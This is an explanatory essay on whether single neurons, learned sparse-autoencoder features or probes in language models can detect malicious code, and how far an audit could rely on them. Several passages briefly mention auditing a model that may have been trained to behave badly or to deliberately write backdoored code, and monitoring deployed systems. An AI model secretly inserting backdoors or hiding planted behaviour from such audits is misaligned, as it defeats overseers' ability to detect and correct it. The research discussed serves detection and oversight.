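# Circuits, features and single neurons in language models: can a neuron that detects malicious code be found, and could an audit rely on it?

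## What it means to say a neuron detects malicious code

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Developers design only the training process, and the network learns its own parameters during training, so developers mostly do not know what mechanisms result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. A researcher can split the network into components and work out what each one does, or can start with a concept, such as malicious code, and look for a component that corresponds to it. Either approach may lead a researcher to conclude that "this neuron detects malicious code". Whether that claim is true depends on what the researcher counts as a neuron and as malicious code, and above all on what they mean by "detects".

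### The parts of a language model

A large language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. It splits the text into tokens, which can be short words, fragments of longer ones, punctuation marks and, in code, often a function name or a single bracket. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. OLMo-7B, an open model, has 32 layers.

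A layer has two halves. Attention moves information between token positions. Each attention head works out how much weight the current token should give to every earlier token, and brings over a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each position on its own. The MLPs hold most of a model's parameters, which is one reason why *Tripwire* (2026), a paper on neurons involved in refusing harmful requests, concentrates on them. Both halves add to the vector they receive and do not replace it, so a single running vector at each position, the residual stream, goes up through the whole model:

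x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

(The formulas leave out a rescaling step before each half.) After the last layer the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes the line where a script opens a credentials file, it has no access to the later line that names the server where the contents will go. A neuron that fires on the earlier line can therefore respond, at most, to code that looks like the beginning of a theft.

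### The neuron and its two signs

The hidden units of the MLP are its neurons, often more than ten thousand per layer. In most current models each neuron has three fixed vectors of weights: w_gate, w_up and w_down. With x as the (rescaled) residual stream at some token, the neuron's activation is

a(x) = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_up · x)

and its contribution, the vector it adds to the stream, is

a(x) × w_down.

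The dot product w · x is large when x points the same way as w, and negative when it points the opposite way. SiLU, also known as Swish, is the function z / (1 + e^(−z)). It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. The gate therefore works as a soft switch, while the other product supplies the activation's size and sign. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) describe the neuron as reading two directions in the stream and writing along a third, which never changes.

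Suppose the gate product is 3, which SiLU turns into about 2.86. If the up product is 2, the activation is about 5.7 and the neuron adds 5.7 times w_down. If the up product is −2, the activation is about −5.7 and the neuron subtracts the same amount, which is an equally strong effect in the opposite direction. Older designs used functions such as ReLU, which sets every negative input to zero, so it made sense for a tool to list only a neuron's largest positive activations. For a gated neuron, such a tool misses the negative activations, which can be most of the neuron's activity.

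Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, describe a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output vector points towards the token "again". Its weights led them to expect mostly positive activations. Over some 20 million tokens of text, 67.7% of its activations had a positive gate product and a negative up product, and the strongest of these tended to come just before adverbs like "meanwhile" and "instead". The link with "again" appeared only where both products were negative (17.34% of activations), for example on the word "once". The nonlinearity's small negative outputs can matter too. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* zeroed only the negative inputs to the nonlinearity in a small set of neurons, and the model's grammar deteriorated sharply. Doing the same to many more neurons outside the set left grammar largely intact.

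In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate "poles". Anyone who reports a malicious-code neuron needs to do the same and state which sign corresponds to malicious code.

Papers use the word "neuron" for different things. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applies it to any single coordinate of the vectors that pass between layers, and notes that other researchers reserve it for MLP units. *Tripwire* counts the gate half and the up half of one unit as two neurons. For the claim about malicious code, the whole MLP unit, with its one activation a(x), is a better choice than an arbitrary coordinate of the residual stream, because the nonlinearity acts on each MLP unit separately.

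### Features, directions and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this is Python" or "this passage concerns San Francisco". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each feature as a direction, a fixed vector in the space of its activations. A direction may coincide with one neuron or involve hundreds. Polysemantic neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things. They led many researchers to study learned features instead, which are the units of a second network trained to separate the directions.

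A circuit is a set of neurons or features, and the connections between them, that carries out some behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, look for features first and then for the circuits in which they interact. A circuit for detecting credential theft, for example, might contain attention heads that link the reading of a file to a later network call, neurons that respond to the pair, and other neurons that push the output towards "malicious". A neuron said to detect malicious code would be one step in such a circuit.

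Researchers have known for years that a single unit can track a recognisable concept. In 2017 Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found one unit in a network trained on Amazon reviews that tracked whether a review was favourable. In 2021 Goh and colleagues found units in an image model that responded to photographs, drawings and the written name of the same subject. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites both among the early evidence that neurons correspond to concepts. However, neither network was a present-day language model, and a favourable review can usually be recognised from its wording, whereas malice can be recognised that way much less often.

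### Two scripts with nearly the same calls

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious package as one in which an adversary has intentionally embedded harmful functionality. In one of its examples, from March 31, 2026, attackers uploaded a version of the popular package litellm that harvested cloud credentials and API keys, with an estimated 40,000 downloads affected.

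When a developer installs a package with an install script of that sort, the script finds the cloud credentials in the home directory, bundles them and sends them to a server. A backup script goes through the same directory, bundles the files, including the credentials, and also sends them to a server. Most of the function calls are the same. But the owner of the files chose to run the backup and owns the server it uses, while the install script runs without anyone asking for it and sends the data to a stranger. The code shows that one script runs at installation and the other on a schedule, but it usually doesn't show who owns the server.

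Ryan and colleagues make the same point about the warning signs that analysts look for, which may be harmless alone but malicious in combination. They asked 13 language models to pick out such signs in 370 malicious packages. The models missed 29.3% of cases of shell command execution, which has a recognisable form in code, and 87.9% of cases of decoy functionality, where a package does something ordinary to look legitimate. These figures measure the models' answers and are not direct evidence about neurons. But if a model's answers track the surface form of code much better than its purpose, the model's neurons may well do the same.

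Several other things sit close to malicious code, and a neuron could respond to any of them:

- Vulnerable code has a flaw that someone else can exploit. If the backup script builds a shell command out of unchecked file names, an attacker can plant a file whose name runs a command. Its author meant no harm.
- Insecure code that the model itself writes may have exactly the same flaw, but here the model is producing the script and not reading it. *GoodVibe* (2026), a paper on safer code generation, looks for "security neurons" with this problem in mind.
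- Prose about malware, such as a news story on the litellm attack, contains no working code at all.

Templeton and colleagues found learned features that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of them. Such a feature is coherent and useful for some purposes, but a scanner built on it would flag security newsletters. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour wants to detect a different case, in which the model itself deliberately writes malicious code, such as a backdoor in the backup script.

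### Four readings of the claim

"This neuron detects malicious code" can mean at least four things, and a neuron may fit only one of them.

Saying that a neuron detects malicious code may mean only that it fires on malicious code. To support this claim, a researcher has to report the share of labelled malicious samples on which the neuron fires. The samples should be of varied kinds and separate from those used to find the neuron. The researcher should decide beforehand which sign and threshold count as firing, and how to turn token activations into one result per script, because a neuron has one activation per token and a script may have hundreds of tokens. *Tripwire* takes the value at the last token of a prompt; taking the highest value anywhere in the script would give a different detector.

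A list of the passages that activate the neuron most is weak evidence even for this modest reading, because it leaves out everything the neuron missed. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested learned features in the small model Gemma 2 2B for such misses. They had another language model write new texts resembling each feature's activating examples, then checked whether the feature fired on them. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, only 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The activating examples alone would not have revealed these misses, and the same risk applies to neurons.

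A stronger reading is that the neuron fires on malicious code and on little else. Templeton and colleagues call this specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when the unit is active. Testing it requires hard negative examples, including backup scripts, administration tools, vulnerable code and articles about malware, because a comparison with random text would prove very little. The ratio of benign to malicious code also matters. Ryan and colleagues estimate that PyPI, the main public repository of Python packages, has about 73 benign packages for each malicious one. If a neuron fired on 95% of the malicious packages and 5% of the benign ones, nearly four in five of its alarms would be false.

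Some evidence for these two readings comes from work on detecting harmful text, which is a broader and probably easier target than harmful code. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons they selected in open models generally detect harmful text better than keyword search does, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

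A further claim is that the model uses the neuron when it judges or writes code. Detection data cannot establish this. Sharkey and colleagues observe that classifiers trained on activations pick up correlations and not causes, and the same holds for a neuron chosen because it correlates with a label. To test the claim, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation, see whether the model's verdict or its code changes, and compare the effect with that of similar changes to other neurons.

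Two findings suggest that what a neuron fires on can differ from what the model uses it for. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. On that prompt alone, it might be mistaken for a hacking neuron, but it is also active on a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it contributes the name "John". *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), a study of how a model recognises vulnerable code, found that the model relies mainly on attention heads that respond to safe patterns, such as boundary checks, and less on the flaws themselves. In a model like that, a neuron could fire reliably on flawed code and have little effect on the verdict.

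Judging code and writing code also need separate tests. *GoodVibe* finds its security neurons by measuring how sensitive the model's error is to each neuron when the model labels snippets as secure or insecure. This is evidence about how the model judges code, but only an experiment on generated code can show whether the same neurons affect the code it writes.

The strongest claim is that the neuron represents harmful intent rather than a surface sign of it. The natural test compares scripts that make nearly the same calls for different purposes, such as one that steals credentials and one that backs them up. If the neuron fires equally on both, it detects code that reads credentials and uploads them, which may be worth knowing but is a different concept. The test also needs versions of the same theft written in another programming language or with different function names, to check that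 the neuron still fires when the surface changes.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that learned features for classifying malicious prompts are susceptible to shortcuts, which are accidental regularities in a dataset that correlate with the label. Code datasets can have them too. The malicious packages that Ryan and colleagues studied had a median length of 36 lines, while their initial pool of benign packages had a median of 288, so they selected short benign packages for the comparison. Without that step, a neuron that only tracked file length could have looked like a malware detector. Neurons are also limited by the information in the text. If the text doesn't establish who owns the server, neither the model nor its neurons can reliably distinguish malicious from benign intent.

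None of the four readings, even if true, would show that the model is inclined to write malware. Templeton and colleagues give a similar warning about features for deception, since a model may know about lies without being able to lie, or be able to lie without doing so.

To establish that a neuron detects malicious code, researchers first have to choose a unit to study, and they disagree about whether it should be the single neuron or the learned feature. They then search for candidates, test whether each one detects malicious code, and intervene on it to find out whether the model uses it. They also have to place any surviving candidate in a circuit and check their account of that circuit against the full model. The neuron may then be worth trying in an audit for planted behaviour or in a monitor on a deployed system, and an auditor can begin to decide how much to claim based on it.

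## Why researchers turned from neurons to learned features

An investigator looking for a malicious-code detector must first decide which units of the model to search. Many researchers looked for an alternative to neurons, even though the model already has them, because a neuron can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things.

### From the cat-and-car neuron to superposition

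The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that this neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The researchers ruled out a subtle shared property by generating images that activate the neuron, which showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

A neuron with several meanings makes a circuit hard to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could represent any of 25 pairings of meanings. Olah and colleagues still thought the typical neuron in their image models was understandable. Language models looked less promising. In 2020 Geva and colleagues found that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*.

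Olah and colleagues suspected that networks spread features across many neurons to fit more features in, and called this superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues then produced superposition in small networks trained on artificial data (*Toy Models of Superposition*, 2022). One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

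### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest useful case has three features, A, B and C, at 120 degrees to one another in a plane:

A = (0.87, 0.5)

B = (−0.87, 0.5)

C = (0, −1)

Suppose A stands for code that reads credentials, B for Korean text and C for academic citations. The network stores the sum of the active features' directions. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of that sum with the feature's direction. The dot product of a direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees.

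| Active features | Readouts for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the interference is all negative, so a ReLU removes it and the output is exactly right. With two, each comes out at half strength. With three, the directions cancel and all the outputs are zero.

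The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is independently active on 1% of inputs, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, that share rises to 57%. Real models have thousands of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can have very many features with little interference between any two.

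If the two coordinates are two neurons, the second takes the value 0.5 both on code that reads credentials and on Korean text. It looks polysemantic, even though each feature has its own direction. Recovering those directions from the stored vectors is difficult because different combinations of features can produce the same vector. For example, A and B both at strength 1 give the same vector as A and B both at strength 1.5 with C at 0.5. If features are usually inactive, though, the explanation that uses fewer of them is more likely to be correct.

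It is less clear how much of this carries over to large models, and Elhage and colleagues were cautious about it. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) imagine a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, only one of which occurs at a time, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training would therefore favour the polysemantic neuron even without superposition. When the same researchers trained models to have extremely sparse activations, they still got polysemantic neurons. They gave up on building models whose neurons each had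 a single meaning, and tried instead to extract features with a single meaning from ordinary models.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The tool they used was a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

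z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line is the encoder. W_enc has one row for each learned feature, often tens of thousands, so z is much longer than x. Each entry of z is one feature's activation. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each activation by that feature's direction (a column of W_dec) and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of x. The two b terms are learned offsets.

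The loss has two parts. The squared error is large when the approximation is poor, and the penalty ‖z‖₁, the sum of the activations, is large when the SAE uses many features or uses them strongly. The number λ sets the trade-off between the two. Training doesn't specify what each feature should respond to, so researchers find out afterwards by reading the texts that activate it.

The penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large. Gao and colleagues therefore used a variant called TopK, which keeps the k largest activations, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. Features can also stop firing altogether during training, which happened to up to 90% of the features in their SAEs when they took no countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% stopped firing in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4.

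A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to produce that layer's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the model but doesn't simplify the MLP's own computation, which still runs through many neurons. A transcoder can replace that computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, shows that an earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one equals the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, which anyone can compute from the transcoders' weights. This makes transcoders useful in attribution graphs. Transcoder features also didn't seem harder to understand than SAE features. When the researchers examined 50 random features of each kind without knowing which kind each one was, they judged 41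 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

### The 2023 comparison

*Towards Monosemanticity* made the strongest early case for learned features. Bricken and colleagues trained a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, then trained SAEs of various sizes on 8 billion of its MLP activations. They studied one SAE with 4,096 features most closely.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Subtracting the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic. No single neuron was equivalent to the feature, so an investigator who looked only at single neurons would have missed it. The neuron whose activity followed the feature most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, and the feature drew substantially on 27 neurons.

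One of the researchers scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The score reflected how confident the researcher was in an explanation of the unit, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the unit's activations and its effect on the output. The examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, since polysemantic neurons often seem to respond to only one thing when they activate most strongly. The median feature scored 12 out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, which means the researcher couldn't form a hypothesis about what it did. In an automated version, a language model used each unit's description to predict which tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.

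The gap is large, but the model was tiny and one of the paper's authors did the scoring. SAEs also worked on much bigger models, including Claude 3 Sonnet, where Templeton and colleagues found the vulnerability features.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE's output only approximates its input, and the part it drops can matter a good deal. To test this, researchers usually splice the SAE into the model, so that later layers receive x̂ in place of x, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this with their 16-million-feature SAE, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

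The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, "loss recovered", which compares the damage from splicing in the SAE with the damage from replacing the activations with zeros. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that this measure is misleading because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model. In an example from the replies, the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE spliced in and 13 with the activations zeroed. The SAE then recovers about 90% of the loss, even though a rise from 2 to 3 means the model is much less capable. Other researchers in the discussion largely agreed, but one guessed that SAEs could still be useful and suggested judging them on practical tasks.

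For an audit, it matters whether the part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct contains what the auditor is looking for. Some evidence comes from Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who trained classifiers to detect harmful requests. On familiar data, classifiers that saw only the SAE's reconstruction scored only about 0.002 lower than those that saw the original activations. On new kinds of prompts, they scored 0.048 lower.

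### Good scores from random networks

Researchers often rate SAE features with an automated interpretability score. One language model describes the texts on which a feature fires, and another tries to predict from the description where else the feature will fire. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high score shows that the model has learned the feature. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector.

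In many settings the random models scored about as well as the trained ones, and in the largest model the results overlapped. The control stayed near chance. The random models probably did well because text has plenty of structure before a model processes it. A feature that fires only on the word "file" is easy to describe, and a random network can produce one. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models this number rose in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, whereas in random models features tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens.

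Bricken and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They shuffled the weights of their one-layer model and got mostly single-word features, plus others they couldn't make sense of. They also had a good argument for features in trained models: an SAE is trained without information about what the later parts of the model do with an activation, so if a feature has sensible effects on the output, those effects can't come from patterns in the text alone.

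In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues left the language models intact and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting point. These SAEs nearly matched ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting a concept with a single feature (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72).

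"Close" allowed a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6. The detection score is more worrying, because in one comparison the completely fixed version reached 0.70 and matched the ordinary SAE. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with almost any label by chance. The same problem affects searches for malicious-code features and searches through hundreds of thousands of neurons.

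Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. Three of the four types of SAE they tried recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. All four explained 71% of the variance in the data, but almost all the features they recovered were the most common ones. Malicious code is presumably rare in the text used to train most SAEs, so a general-purpose SAE may well have no feature for it. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

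### Different SAEs, different features

Neurons are fixed once the model is trained, but learned features depend on the SAE. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to the random starting point as a known problem with SAEs, citing a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose which found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. Bricken and colleagues, however, trained a second copy of their model from a different starting point and found close matches for their Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 features, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. They had picked those four features because they were easy to analyse.

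As an SAE grows, one broad feature tends to split into several narrow ones. One of Bricken and colleagues' SAEs had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A feature for credential theft might similarly split by programming language, and an auditor who monitored only the Python version would miss the others. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that larger SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately, but that their performance on practical tasks often levels off or gets worse.

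Bushnaq suggests a deeper reason why there may be no single correct set of features. Suppose a model represents a thousand animals as combinations of fifty attributes, such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use size for animals, houses and economies alike. Describing the model in terms of animals makes the circuits that use size hard to understand, and describing it in terms of attributes does the same to the elephant circuits. Another commenter replied that the attributes are the real units and the animals are combinations of them. Bushnaq answered that this wouldn't help anyone recognise a circuit that reads the elephant direction. If he is right, better training won't produce a single correct set.

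### Learned features against simple probes

The most practical objection to learned features is that a probe, a much simpler tool, often works better. A probe is a small classifier, typically logistic regression, trained on the model's activations for labelled examples. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary probes with probes that used features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. For each dataset, they chose the best method on validation data and scored it on test data, once with SAE probes among the options and once without.

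Under normal conditions the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no consistent advantage when training examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test data differed from the training data, although the researchers had expected them to help in these cases. A feature that recognised the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 in English, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. A feature that detects malicious code in one programming language might similarly fail in another.

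In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE features when they used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried Anthropic's approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% when they let ordinary probes combine information across tokens too. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe this as a recurring pattern, and a discouraging one, since "we really wanted SAEs to win". *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, also says that the choice of baseline matters, but that it may not explain every disagreement between studies that used different models and data.

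Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to detecting malicious code. Their ordinary probe detected harmful requests almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 even on kinds of prompts not seen in training. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. Combinations of about 20 features could, but they did worse on the new prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team weren't sure why. The SAE may have failed to learn the concept, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of the concepts the model uses. Because of these results, the team moved away from basic research on SAEs.

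Newer SAEs have narrowed the gap only a little. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a type that beats earlier SAEs on a standard benchmark but improves only marginally on the 113 datasets. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which uses artificial data with known features, probes score 0.974 and the best SAE scores about 0.88.

Smith and colleagues still found SAEs useful for spotting flaws in their data. One SAE feature separated their harmful and harmless examples very well because it responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and other giveaways before training their probes, so the SAE contributed to the probes' excellent results. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE features to find similar flaws in datasets, but showed that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

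### Choosing a unit

A probe is the natural starting point for someone who already has labelled malicious and benign code. It takes little compute to train and works on the original activations, so it has no reconstruction error. But it can find only what the labels describe, and it will readily learn a superficial cue such as file length. Any neuron or learned feature proposed as a detector should be compared with a probe.

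Learned features make more sense when the auditor doesn't know what to look for, as with a model that may have been trained to behave badly in some unknown way. SAEs and transcoders need no labels and can pick up concepts that are spread over many neurons. However, they take a lot of computing. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor for each SAE, and each covered one layer of a fairly small model. SAEs and transcoders also miss rare features and introduce reconstruction errors, which can add up when an investigator uses them at several layers at once. If a search with them finds nothing, that is weak evidence that the bad behavior is absent.

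Neurons are already part of the model, and they leave no reconstruction error, since an MLP's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions (plus a constant in some models). Two auditors examining the same model also see the same neurons, and they need labels only to choose and test candidates. But neurons cover only the MLPs, and a concept may have no neuron of its own. The main objection has always been that most neurons are unreadable, and the 2023 evidence for this came from a model with 512 of them. In 2026 Cammarata and researchers at Anthropic revisited the question in much larger models and came to a different view.

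## Whether single neurons can be read after all

In October 2026 Cammarata published a long essay arguing that most neurons in modern language models make sense without an SAE to untangle them first. He was an unlikely person to argue this, because he had coauthored *Zoom In*, which made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. Two technical papers followed in November, one from his colleagues at the startup Goodfire and one from Anthropic, and so did several objections.

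Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. It therefore helps that some of the evidence comes from researchers outside the company.

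### One main job per pole

Each neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. Cammarata roughly estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. The share of whole neurons with a single job could be lower than 90%. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side, and those two jobs could still differ.

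The earlier figures were far lower. The median neuron in the 2023 one-layer model scored 0 out of 14, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the increase to better tools and more modern models. He may be right, but "one main job, with offshoots" is also an easier standard to meet than a rubric that gives specific explanations higher scores, so these numbers don't show how much of the improvement comes from the neurons themselves.

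Cammarata acknowledges that the estimate depends on how many weak activations the rater includes and on what the rater counts as one thing. A Donald Trump neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. A strict rater could call either neuron a mixture. The tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Because they used only the preceding text as context, they listed unrelated functions for the *Titanic* neuron when it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

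He puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% in small samples limited to strong activations. He once removed the overall score from the essay, but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a number. An auditor should likewise treat the 90% as a rough indication of what most neurons are like, not as an error rate.

### How a neuron acquires several meanings

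Much of the argument is about why one neuron responds to several things. Under superposition, a network with too few neurons represents unrelated features with the same neuron, and the pairings are close to arbitrary. Knowing one meaning of a neuron then tells an investigator almost nothing about the others. Cammarata thinks most of the apparent mixing has a more ordinary cause, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something similar, and then from that to something else. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its training history shows how its meanings are connected.

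This account is easier to test than superposition, since a researcher can save copies of a model during training and watch a neuron change. But a person can connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps, so a plausible story about how one meaning led to another is not strong evidence. A researcher could get better evidence by mixing real pairs of meanings with random ones and testing whether raters who don't know which are which judge the real pairs to be more closely related.

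The original evidence for superposition in real networks came from InceptionV1, and Cammarata now rejects his own reading of it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape found in both. Olah and colleagues had concluded from generated images that cats and cars shared no such property.

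The second piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a feature for cars seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car signal in a combination of dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata reports that no later neuron does, and that as far as he knows nobody has published a second circuit with this structure. If no later neuron recovers the signal, there is little reason to call the pattern storage. This is a good argument against the example, though the lack of a second one would be stronger evidence if many people had looked for one.

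His retraining experiments are stronger evidence. When he first studied InceptionV1, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions of the same size, on the same data, with later architectural improvements designed by other researchers to help deep layers learn. In those versions, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. If the network had mixed its concepts because it lacked room for them, these improvements should not have helped so much, because they added no room.

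Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small models represented broader concepts rather than combinations of unrelated things. For example, a small model had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger model had several neurons for particular kinds. These models were image classifiers, however, and the essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, has much less controlled evidence about language models.

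### Testing descriptions of neurons

Tigges and colleagues, a Goodfire team that includes Cammarata, ran more exact tests on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts. A router selects a few of them for each token, and a separate "shared" expert runs on every token.

The team first tested how many of a token's activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, a form of ablation (removing a component's contribution). The model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose by 2.9%. If the experts had relied mainly on the combined effect of thousands of faint activations, the loss should have risen much more. Most of a neuron's influence came when its activation was above its own 97th percentile or below its 3rd, and people also find those activations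 easiest to describe.

However, an average loss can hide a large effect on rare text. If one token in a thousand belonged to malicious code and the ablation doubled the loss on those tokens, the overall loss would rise by only about 0.1%. The result shows that strong activations account for most of the neurons' effect on ordinary text, but an auditor interested in something rare would have to repeat the test on examples of it.

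Next, the team traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. This method counts meanings by how the model handles passages, so two passages that seem unrelated to a reader can belong to one mode. Tigges and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people disagree about what a single concept is, but they still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

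They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. A description is useful only if it predicts something, and the team tested in several ways whether these did.

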